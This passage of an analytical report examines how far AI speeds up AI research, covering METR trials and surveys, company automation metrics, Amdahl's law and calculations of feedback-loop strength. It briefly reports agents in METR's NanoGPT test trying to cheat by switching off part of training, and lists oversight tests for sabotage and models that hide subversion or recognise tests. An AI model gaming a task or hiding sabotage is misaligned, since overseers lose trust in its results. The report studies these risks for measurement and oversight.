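METR ran the most rigorous early test of uplift between February and June 2025. Sixteen software developers with an average of five years' experience completed 246 tasks on projects they were already working on (Fortune, 2025). The developers described each task in advance, a random draw determined whether they could use AI for it, and they recorded how long it took. Because the assignment was random, the tasks on which AI was allowed should have been no easier or harder on average than the others.

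Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, which is an uplift of 0.84. The developers believed AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, so they misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points.

That result applies to the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, in which 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, completed more than 800 tasks. The table shows the results from METR (2026), converted to uplift.

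| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Uplift | Confidence interval for uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19 per cent | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Second trial, original developers | −18 per cent | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4 per cent | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Both of the later intervals include 1, so AI may have made no difference. METR puts little weight on these results because the developers who expected the most from AI increasingly refused to take part. They didn't want to do half their work without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

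Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 20 hours by hand, and AI cuts two of them to two hours each and has no effect on the rest. The true uplift is 200 hours divided by 164, or 1.22. If he submits only the other eight, the trial will measure an uplift of 1.

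METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. Working time was also hard to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, or ran several agents at once. One developer completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

METR is considering experiments that are shorter and pay participants more, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each person to work either with or without AI for all their tasks. That would stop participants from holding back tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. All of these designs become more expensive as AI improves, because the extra time needed to do a task without AI keeps growing.

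Neither trial studied AI researchers. Maintaining open-source software resembles part of their work, but it doesn't include waiting for a training run or deciding which experiment should get the chips.

### Asking the researchers

Surveys cost far less and can reach people who would never agree to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

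Speed and value increase by different amounts because people take on different tasks once AI makes some of them faster. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on analysis, and each hour produced one unit of value. AI doesn't help with the analysis, but it can build interactive charts of her data. She now spends 30 hours on analysis and ten on charts that would have taken 90 hours by hand and are worth 20 units. Her week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so her speed has tripled. But the value of her week's work has risen only from 40 units to 50, an uplift of 1.25x. If we had timed only her analysis, we would have found no uplift.

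METR considers value closer to what matters for research progress, but people find it harder to estimate. The survey asked respondents how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of the value they would have delivered without it in the same time. Someone who would have needed two months instead of one should answer "half" to the second question, but the answers to the two questions were inconsistent.

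Looking back, respondents put their uplift at 1.3 in March 2025. They put it at 2 in March 2026 and expected 2.5 a year later. METR's first trial, which was running in March 2025 with different developers, found that AI slowed them down. METR would like to survey the same respondents again to see whether they report the gains they predicted.

Several things suggest the answers are too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged themselves in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

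It is unclear how much to discount such answers. Surveys generally report larger gains than experiments do, but most of the experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later, so some of the gap may be real progress. METR knows of only one study that measured both reported and actual gains for the same people, its own 2025 trial. That trial found an error of 40 points with the tools of that time, which is weak evidence of the size of the error now.

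The most widely quoted high figure comes from a March 2026 poll in which Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff about Claude Mythos Preview, and the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, according to gentic.news. Cunningham and colleagues use the number in a rough estimate of the feedback loop, but they think it is very likely too high. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys compare how long their current tasks would take with and without AI. By that method, the researcher with the charts would report an uplift of 3. Anthropic's staff were also rating their own employer's product.

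Anthropic asked a smaller group of 18 people a more concrete question, whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher if engineers spent three months improving the software around it. Four thought it could. Their answers are some evidence of the model's ability, but we can't convert them into a rate of progress.

METR advises companies to define the quantity they are asking about, ask about value instead of speed, and put the questions to managers or to staff who study productivity. Managers already have to judge whether AI tools were worth the money, so they may have thought harder about the alternative to buying them.

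### Counting code

Code output can be measured without relying on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged (accepted into the company's shared software) roughly eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote 80 per cent of the merged code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, though a headline in The Decoder gave the figure as more than 90 per cent.

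The difference between 80 and 90 per cent matters more than it seems to. If people wrote nearly all of the code in 2024, total output has risen eightfold since then, and Claude now writes 80 per cent of it, each engineer writes 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024, on top of directing Claude. If Claude writes 90 per cent, each engineer writes 0.8 times as much. We can't tell from these figures whether Claude has replaced the engineers' own coding or added to it.

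Lines of code are also a poor measure of research. An AI system may write 300 lines where a person would have written 50, and it may write them for a tool that is barely worth having. Anthropic's researchers estimate that their own output rose only half as much as the number of merged lines, and even that is probably an overestimate.

The Next Web reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, and that the company considers this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

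### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 80 hours of work in a 100-hour project ten times faster, those 80 hours shrink to eight and the other 20 stay the same. The project then takes 28 hours, an overall speed-up of about 3.6-fold. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speed-up could never exceed fivefold.

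| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80 per cent | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95 per cent | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 100 |

By this formula, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported requires AI to make about 83 per cent of their work ten times faster, or 75 per cent of it instantaneous. That could be true of someone who spends nearly all day writing code, but it is harder to believe of a researcher who spends much of the week waiting for experiments and discussing the results.

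The work that AI doesn't speed up also takes a larger share of the time. In the 100-hour project, its share rises from 20 per cent to 71 per cent. If that work is mostly code review, a laboratory will be tempted to review less carefully. It would then merge more code, but it would lose some of the apparent gain later, when engineers fixed the faults they had let through.

Amdahl's formula assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. If they switch to tasks that AI has made faster, as the researcher with the charts did, they can gain somewhat more than the formula predicts. The formula still explains why the parts of research that AI does badly deserve the most attention.

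One of these parts is judgement about what to try next. Anthropic compared the next steps that Claude proposed in research sessions with the ones its researchers had chosen. According to gentic.news, the best model's proposal was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This suggests that judgement is becoming less of a bottleneck, although picking the next step in a session is much easier than choosing a research programme, where a mistake may take months to show.

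### The automation share

Anthropic also publishes the best-known estimate of the automation share. Its R&D Automation Index grades the company's AI research by how much responsibility Claude has for it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work at this level, which Anthropic calls AL4.

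Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model might overrate work that reads like its own, and a newer model might grade the same project differently from an older one, which would change the index even if the research had not changed. Anthropic could check for both problems by having people grade a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, and by having the latest model grade February's work again.

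Even a perfectly graded 26 per cent is consistent with very different amounts of uplift. Suppose a team used to do 100 equally demanding tasks a month. If AI takes over 26 of them and the team spends the saved time on more work of the same mix, output rises by up to 35 per cent. But if the team keeps doing its 100 tasks and AI leads 35 extra ones that are worth almost nothing, AI also leads 26 per cent of the tasks (35 out of 135), yet the research goes hardly any faster.

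OpenAI has announced a milestone instead of a percentage. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it claimed that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Such a system saves much more time if each intervention takes an expert five minutes than if it takes two hours, and the claim to have built an intern doesn't show how long the interventions take.

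OpenAI's figures on computing power are harder to dispute but harder to interpret. The 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding amounts to a doubling every 27 days. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started below 1 per cent, but it could now be anything from a tiny fraction to most of the total. Cunningham and colleagues take the growth as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to OpenAI's researchers. This is reasonable, because companies don't usually give scarce chips to useless tools. But the share measures what OpenAI puts into automated research, and the results could be growing much more slowly.

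### What an agent achieves for the money

We can measure what AI can contribute by itself by giving an agent and a group of people the same research problem and comparing what each achieves per dollar. METR (2026) calls its version of this measure the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which the agent and the people produce the same improvement. The agent is the better choice until the budget reaches that level, after which people are. Earlier tests had repeatedly found the same pattern, with agents making quick progress on a small budget and then getting stuck.

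METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two minutes over 82 records. Two prolific contributors told METR that cutting the time by a further 1 per cent takes about 16 hours of work, most of which goes into ideas that fail. At $150 an hour, each 1 per cent costs roughly $2,500.

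METR then gave AI agents a record from March 2026 to improve on and a budget of about $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but when METR retested their final programs, it found that the gains were random variation in training time. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, whereas people would have gained about 4 per cent for the same money. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 of total human effort on the contest.

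The contest's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the changes made by the better agents were good enough to accept, but he described most of them as adjustments to settings. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off part of the training just before the finish.

An agent's horizon differs from the amount of money it saves. Suppose an agent finds a 1 per cent gain for $500 and then never finds another. Its horizon is $2,500, because people would have charged that much for the same gain, but it saves only $2,000. If the true human cost were $5,000, the horizon would double, but the gain would still be 1 per cent. METR's estimate of human costs is very uncertain, so the gain is the safer number to quote.

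An agent worth hiring once for $1,000 isn't worth hiring ten times over. METR explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. Agents can pick the low apples more cheaply than people can, but once those are gone, another agent of the same kind finds nothing to pick. An agent will therefore do worse on a problem that similar agents have already worked on. It may do misleadingly well if its developer trained it on that problem, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains its models on NanoGPT.

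The Decoder points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which are newer than the models in the study. The results are therefore already dated, and repeating the study with current models would be more informative than further analysis of the old runs. If agents' returns eventually no longer diminish faster than people's, the two curves will not cross and the horizon will be undefined. METR notes that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automating the field.

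Ideas are also unusually easy to test on NanoGPT. A contestant can check one in minutes, whereas verifying a change to the training of a frontier model may cost millions of dollars. The study also covers agents working alone, although most researchers work alongside them. A person who leaves the easier improvements to an agent and works on the harder ones should do better than either would alone, but METR has not measured that combination.

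### Fourteen measures for companies

Any one of these figures can mislead, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track 14 of them together.

| Measure | What a company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks | AI scores on tasks such as replicating papers | Real research is less tidy |
| Comparative trials | Results of people, AI, and both together on the same tasks | High cost, and results that vary with people's skill |
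| Oversight tests | How often monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research | No evidence on whether AI would try this unprompted |
| Misalignment tests | How readily models deceive, cheat or sabotage | Models may recognise the test |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Many possible causes |
| Staff surveys | Self-reported AI use and productivity gains | Subjective answers |
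| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Staff may understate it |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, from tracking software | Thinking away from the screen goes unseen |
| Defects | Faults in AI's work, by how closely people reviewed it | Reviewers may miss the kinds of errors AI makes |
| Subversion incidents | AI's attempts to undermine real research | AI may hide them |
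| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| Uses of compute | Split between training, experiments, internal AI and customers | Categories differ between companies |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Also rises with larger training runs |
| AI permissions | What AI may do with and without approval | Practice may differ from the rules |

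About half of the list concerns whether people can still oversee the research, rather than how fast it is going. The two questions are connected, because a laboratory hasn't doubled its research if it produces twice as many results but no longer notices which are wrong.

Some measures are useful mainly because they help explain others. A company that uses more compute for its own AI agents may simply be growing, but if that compute rises relative to what it uses for customers, automation is a better explanation. Similarly, a rising capital share could come from larger training runs or from automation, and the breakdown of compute would help show which.

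Time records would be especially useful for applying Amdahl's law. They would show how much of a researcher's week goes into writing code, how much into directing and reviewing AI, and how much into work done without AI. Chan and colleagues consider time-tracking software moderately feasible, and expect tracking to get easier because AI can sort the activities on a researcher's screen. Staff may object to being watched so closely.

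Headcount is hard to interpret as a measure of AI's contribution, because a laboratory may keep hiring even when AI does most of the work. As long as some essential tasks still require a person, AI makes each person more productive, so the laboratory may want more people until AI can do all of those tasks.

This is also why Chan and colleagues warn that the measures may provide little advance notice of an acceleration. AI could do nearly everything in research while one remaining human task, such as setting the overall direction, limits the pace. Automating that task would barely change the automation share but could speed up progress enormously. In the table for Amdahl's law, increasing the automated share from 95 to 99 per cent with instantaneous AI raises the speed-up from 20-fold to 100-fold.

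Companies would collect most of these data themselves, and might understate automation if they feared regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations corroborate the results, and that companies report the sensitive ones confidentially to governments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has already published figures on its contributors' productivity, AI's role in development and the resources it uses.

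### Research effort per unit of capability

Uplift compares research done with today's AI to research done without AI. The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much more research gets done when today's AI becomes slightly better, so a laboratory that knew its uplift exactly would still not know how strong its loop was.

Two laboratories might adopt the same new model with different results. In the first, uplift was 4 with the old model and stays at 4 with the new one, because reviewers can't keep up. In the second, uplift rises from 1.2 to 1.5. The first laboratory gets far more help from AI, but its research goes no faster with the new model than with the old one. The second gets 25 per cent more out of its researchers than before, and may use the extra work to build the next model sooner.

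The relevant quantity is the elasticity of research effort to capability, which is the percentage increase in effort for each 1% increase in capability. On a logarithmic scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, it is the percentage increase in effort for each added point. Cunningham and colleagues say there is "almost no evidence" on how large it is, because studies of uplift don't report how much more capable the AI became.

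Researchers' output is also only one input to the formula for research effort. If its weight is one third, quadrupling it without adding compute for experiments raises research effort only about 1.6-fold. The formula also counts AI labour separately, so multiplying the number of researchers by their uplift from AI and then adding AI labour counts the same help twice.

Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial to measure what extra capability adds. A laboratory could give a new model to a random half of its researchers and leave the others with the previous one for a while. This would be a real version of Yudkowsky's thought experiment about giving Intel's engineers older or newer computers. It would also avoid much of METR's trouble with recruitment, because people who refuse to work without AI may be willing to use the previous model for a few more weeks.

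But the difference between two successive models might be only a few per cent, and METR's second trial could not measure anything that small. Its estimate for the new developers was uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction. Reducing that to three points would take about 16 times as many tasks. The difference would be much larger and easier to detect between models released a year apart, but few laboratories would keep half their researchers on last year's model.

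## Calculating the strength of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether AI progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs stopped growing, which a curve of past progress can't show. They split the feedback loop into links, estimate how strongly each link responds to the one before it, and combine the results. In principle, a laboratory could do this while its progress still looked steady.

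### Multiplying links and adding loops

Better algorithms affect further research in two ways. First, each discovery directly makes the next one easier or harder to find. Second, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to the research effort that produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this second effect the core feedback loop.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, and elasticities along a route multiply. If 1 per cent better algorithms raise capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability raises research effort by 0.3 per cent, then 1 per cent better algorithms raise research effort by 0.6 per cent. Where two routes lead to the same place, their effects add. In the notation of the Jones model, this gives:

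φ = (1 − β) + λuc

Here u is the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, and c is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. The term 1 − β measures the direct route, and λuc measures the core loop. Their sum, φ, has the same role as in the simple growth equation, so progress keeps accelerating on its own if φ is above 1.

Suppose λ and β are both 0.5. If uc is 0.6, the direct route contributes 0.5 and the core loop 0.3, so φ is 0.8 and progress slows once outside inputs stop growing. If uc doubles to 1.2, φ rises to 1.1 and progress accelerates.

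Estimating λ and β separately is difficult, but the condition needs only their ratio. φ is above 1 whenever λuc is greater than β, which is the same as:

loop strength = (λ/β) × u × c > 1

The first factor is the return to research. In the two examples, loop strength is 0.6 and 1.2. It differs from φ, but the two always cross 1 together. (Burtsev's "reproduction number" has the same dividing line.)

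This form treats human work, AI work and experiments as one pool of research effort, subject to the same diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues can therefore use the history of human research to predict what AI research would achieve. Their prediction would be wrong if AI agents found the easy improvements and then ran out of ideas sooner than people, as they did in METR's NanoGPT experiment.

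### The threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI is a logarithmic scale, so they define capability as e raised to the power of the score. This makes u the proportional rise in research effort for each ECI point. The size of a point doesn't affect the loop strength, because halving it would halve u and double c.

To estimate c, they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute. The observed relationship between training compute and ECI scores then gives a value of about 6.5, which means that each doubling of either adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score.

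They round the return to research to 1, so the loop sustains itself if 6.5 × u is above 1, which requires research effort to rise by about 15 per cent per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so on these figures Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

The threshold can also be stated in terms of METR's time horizon. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. By that rule, research effort would have to rise about 2.2-fold each time the horizon doubled.

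To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show any gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift with Claude Mythos Preview, so the rise in effort per point is:

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent

The resulting loop strength is 0.56, which is too weak to sustain an acceleration. To reach the threshold, effort would have had to rise about 12-fold over those 16 points. (The calculation combines an uplift reported for one model with the score of another. If Mythos Preview were 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the response would be 7 per cent.)

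The first row of the table is the published calibration. The others are additional checks that do not come from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Assumption | Rise in effort per ECI point | Threshold | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published calibration: uplift of 4, return of 1 | 9 per cent | 15 per cent | 0.56 |
| Uplift of 2 | 4 per cent | 15 per cent | 0.28 |
| Uplift of 4, with staff counting for a third of effort | 3 per cent | 15 per cent | 0.19 |
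| Uplift of 2, with staff counting for a third of effort | 1.4 per cent | 15 per cent | 0.09 |
| Uplift of 4, return to research of 2.1 | 9 per cent | 7 per cent | 1.18 |

The conclusion reverses in the last row, which uses the estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, while effort still grows threefold. The METR note on the paper, by two of its contributors, describes the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

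### How much capability comes from better algorithms

The value of 6.5 for c is probably too high, at least for older models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If c were 6.5, this growth alone would have added 9 to 10.5 ECI points a year, but the best score rose by only 8.3 points a year before April 2024. That would leave no gains to attribute to better algorithms. The value may be too high because models trained with more compute are usually newer and have better algorithms too. Unless the regression separates the two effects, its estimate of c includes both.

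We can instead choose c to match the observed progress. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold, the rise before April 2024 implies a c of 3.2 and a threshold of 31 per cent per point. The faster rise after that date, 15.5 points a year, implies a c of 6.0 and a threshold of 17 per cent per point, which is close to the published threshold.

The same check weakens the last row of the table. With efficiency growing tenfold a year and c at 6.5, algorithms alone would have added 15 points a year, which is about the whole rise since 2024. If compute also grew 4.5-fold a year, c must fall to about 4.1, which raises the threshold from 7 per cent to 12, and a response of 9 per cent again falls short. The higher return could still be right if training compute grew much more slowly after 2024, but nobody outside the laboratories can currently check that.

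A loop without extra chips could also have a lower c than the historical record suggests, if new algorithms depend on larger training runs as much as the transformer did.

### How much better AI adds to research

Cunningham and colleagues say little about why they think the fourfold uplift is too high. METR's wider survey of technical workers supports their view. Even the higher of its median answers, an uplift of 2, gives a response of only 4 per cent per point.

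Staff are also only one input to research. If their weight is one third, even a true fourfold uplift raises total effort by 3 per cent per ECI point.

However, 9 per cent is an average over about a year and a half, and the response has probably grown. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could barely do anything useful. If uplift was 1.2 after the first eight of the 16 points and 4 at the end, the response would have been about 2 per cent per point in the first half and 15 per cent in the second, enough to reach the threshold. Anthropic's models were about halfway through the 16 points in autumn 2025, around the time METR's second trial was finding little uplift, though METR thought its estimates were too low.

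More recent reports from Anthropic are higher. The Indian Express reported that employees using the company's most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, a doubling meets the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model is no more than 4.5 ECI points ahead of Mythos 5. Anthropic's recent public models have improved by that much about every two and a half months, so the result would be close to the threshold. If staff account for only a third of research effort, the newer model would have to be no more than 1.5 points ahead to meet it. However, the productivity figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews.

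Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the response without asking anyone how productive they feel:

u = γ × AI labour's share of research spending

γ (gamma) measures how much a better AI is worth in extra copies of the existing one. Its estimated value, between 0.15 and 0.3, is derived from a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, so one extra ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. If AI labour takes a tenth of the research budget, one point raises total effort by 1.5 to 3 per cent.

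The threshold looks distant by this method. With the published values, reaching it would require spending at least half of the research budget on AI labour if γ is 0.3, and slightly more than the whole budget if γ is 0.15. It would be very useful for laboratories to publish the share of their budgets that they actually spend on AI labour.

The estimate of γ is weak because it combines results from two studies that used different tasks and older models. Budget shares are also misleading when spending lags behind what AI can do, and OpenAI's rapid shift of research compute to internal coding suggests that its earlier share may have been far too low. The formula could also miss a sudden change in what AI can do. If a new model produces an idea that no number of copies of the old one would have produced, γ doesn't have a fixed value.

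The response could eventually fall if computing power for experiments becomes the bottleneck. Once AI can write code for every experiment that the chips can run, making it better at coding would add little to progress. Whitfill and Wu estimated how well labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. A cheap alternative would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the chips, and with both. Answers of 1.1, 1.1 and 2 times would suggest that neither input helps much without more of the other, so the loop would weaken as AI labour became plentiful. Answers of 1.4, 1.4 and 2 times would suggest that extra labour helps substantially even with the same number of chips.

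### Loops that run through revenue and chips

Better models also earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a scenario in which chips that cost about $2 an hour to run do the work of a professional and earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Owners would spend much of this income on more chips, which would run more AI workers and train better models. The page rates the evidence for this loop as stronger than for the one that runs through algorithms. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also describes software as one of several possible feedback loops in AI development.

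If these loops share links, we can't judge them one at a time. Cunningham and colleagues use a general condition from a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. It starts with a matrix, a table in which every quantity that accumulates has a row and a column. Each entry is the percentage by which the yearly addition to the row's quantity rises when there is 1 per cent more of the column's quantity. Here is an invented example with two quantities:

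| Yearly addition to | 1 per cent better algorithms | 1 per cent more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 0.6 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Chips | 0.5 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

Neither loop could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.6 is below 1. But if algorithms and chips both increase by 1 per cent, the yearly addition to each rises by 1.1 per cent (0.6 + 0.5). The additions then grow faster than the stocks, so both growth rates rise. If the links between algorithms and chips were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the combined effect would be 0.9, and growth would slow.

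The example is easy because the table is symmetrical. In a real table, equal increases in everything would speed up some quantities more than others, so the calculation finds the mix of increases for which every quantity's yearly addition rises by the same multiple of the rise in its stock. This multiple is called the dominant eigenvalue, and the system sustains its own acceleration if it is above 1.

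For AI, the table includes algorithmic efficiency, data, and the chips used for training, experiments and running AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues simplify the condition to a sum of the core loop and the economic loops, but the simplified version still requires five more elasticities. They leave the estimation for later work.

We can roughly estimate the strength of the loop from capability to revenue to training compute and back. The revenue of AI companies has grown about threefold a year, while the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year. If better models caused all of that growth, each point raised revenue by about 8 per cent. If 1 per cent more revenue buys 1 per cent more new training chips, and c is 6.5, the strength of this loop is about 0.5. Adding the core loop's 0.56 brings the total slightly above 1, even without counting the chips that revenue buys for experiments.

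That figure is close to an upper limit. Revenue would have grown somewhat even if the models had not improved, as more customers learned to use them. Laboratories also get much of their money from investors, who may stop investing before revenue can replace their funding. And if every company spends its extra revenue on chips at the same time, chip prices rise, so each dollar buys fewer.

If we replace company revenue with the output of the whole economy, the strength of the loop is close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. At the current rate, AI would advance by 42 ECI points in that time. Spreading the expected rise in output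 over those points gives a loop strength of about 0.001. AI companies can still grow quickly by taking a larger share of the world's investment, but not indefinitely.

Another loop operates entirely within software. Running models more efficiently provides more AI labour from the same chips, and that labour can be used to find further efficiencies. In the model, this loop could make the system accelerate even if the core loop were too weak to do so alone. In METR's NanoGPT results, extra spending on agents soon stopped being worth the cost, which suggests that the software loop is currently weak.

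### Narrow and broad capability

The strength of the feedback loop concerns only the capabilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate these "narrow" capabilities from "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI could get much better at speeding up training code without getting better at negotiating a contract or running a hospital. In that case, algorithmic efficiency would improve faster, but broad capabilities might not.

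In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues similarly against the idea that superintelligence in every field would soon follow the automation of AI research. Narrow progress seems most likely in areas where a computer can easily check the answers. Naam gives chess, Go, formal mathematics and parts of programming as examples, because a model can practise on unlimited problems and get reliable feedback without waiting for people or physical experiments.

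Broad capability will accelerate too only if the benefit it gets from each improvement in algorithms does not shrink too quickly. If algorithms improved by 100 per cent in one year and 200 per cent in the next, but the gain in broad capability from each 1 per cent improvement fell from 0.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, broad progress would slow down while AI research sped up. A shortage of data on messy, real-world tasks could have this effect.

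The two kinds of capability may not stay separate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI optimising for benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use. An acceleration limited to a narrow range of capabilities could then suddenly spread to others.

AI might also be good at only some parts of AI research, which would limit even the narrow loop. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI is good at improving only the second. Once AI has cut the cost of the second process to $5 million, the total is $55 million. A further 1 per cent saving on that process then reduces the total by only 0.09 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent at the start. If the core loop started with a strength of 1.2, its strength would now be about 0.2. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI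 learned to improve the first process.

Some processes also have hard limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast.

### Naam's estimate

Naam thinks the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale used here. Under the published calibration, it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger. But if staff count for a third of research effort, uplifts of 4 and 2 give loop strengths of 0.19 and 0.09, almost exactly Naam's range. Most of the disagreement could therefore come from whether we treat the staff's reported gains as a gain in all research effort.

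Naam's case rests on diminishing returns at every step and on how little research AI can do alone. Without help, OpenAI's models completed 86 per cent of internal research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could complete with an 80 per cent success rate would have taken a person about 15 minutes. Converting GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score into a METR horizon gives an estimate of around four hours, 16 times as long. Naam concedes that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

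People working with AI could form a strong feedback loop even if the AI never finished a long task by itself, so a short horizon doesn't imply a weak loop.

Naam's more relevant observation is that OpenAI's research horizon in July 2026 was about the same as its average for the first seven months of the year, although the best public models improved by roughly eight ECI points over such a period. This suggests that better models added little to what AI could do alone. But researchers may have given the better models messier tasks of the same length, which would hide an improvement.

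As Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, running more agents doesn't remove the problem. Large groups of agents can solve many problems faster, but their ability to solve harder ones soon levels off. This is a reason to doubt that copies of an existing model could sustain the loop, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when the model itself improves.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion with an economic model, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. They found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. When ideas are harder to find, the same research effort yields less, but the strength of the loop can still exceed 1 if better AI adds enough effort.

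The main evidence on the other side is METR's study of Anthropic, which appeared after Naam's first article and the calibration. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the company's acceleration to AI and saw no convincing sign of a major bottleneck in the next year, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could not explain why the acceleration had lasted, though they might have started it.

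AI can double the pace of research without creating a self-sustaining loop. Suppose AI quadruples research effort once, and later models add nothing more. If λ and β are both 0.5, and staff and chips keep growing as before, the pace of progress immediately doubles. It then falls to about 1.4 times its old level after a year and 1.2 times after two, as ideas get harder to find.

METR found that AI's contribution at Anthropic was still growing, so a single jump doesn't describe it well. But the company was also buying more chips. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. Even if training compute was not the cause, as METR concluded, Anthropic also needs chips to run experiments and AI agents, and any extra chips it buys for them are an outside input.

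## Turning loop strength into a speed

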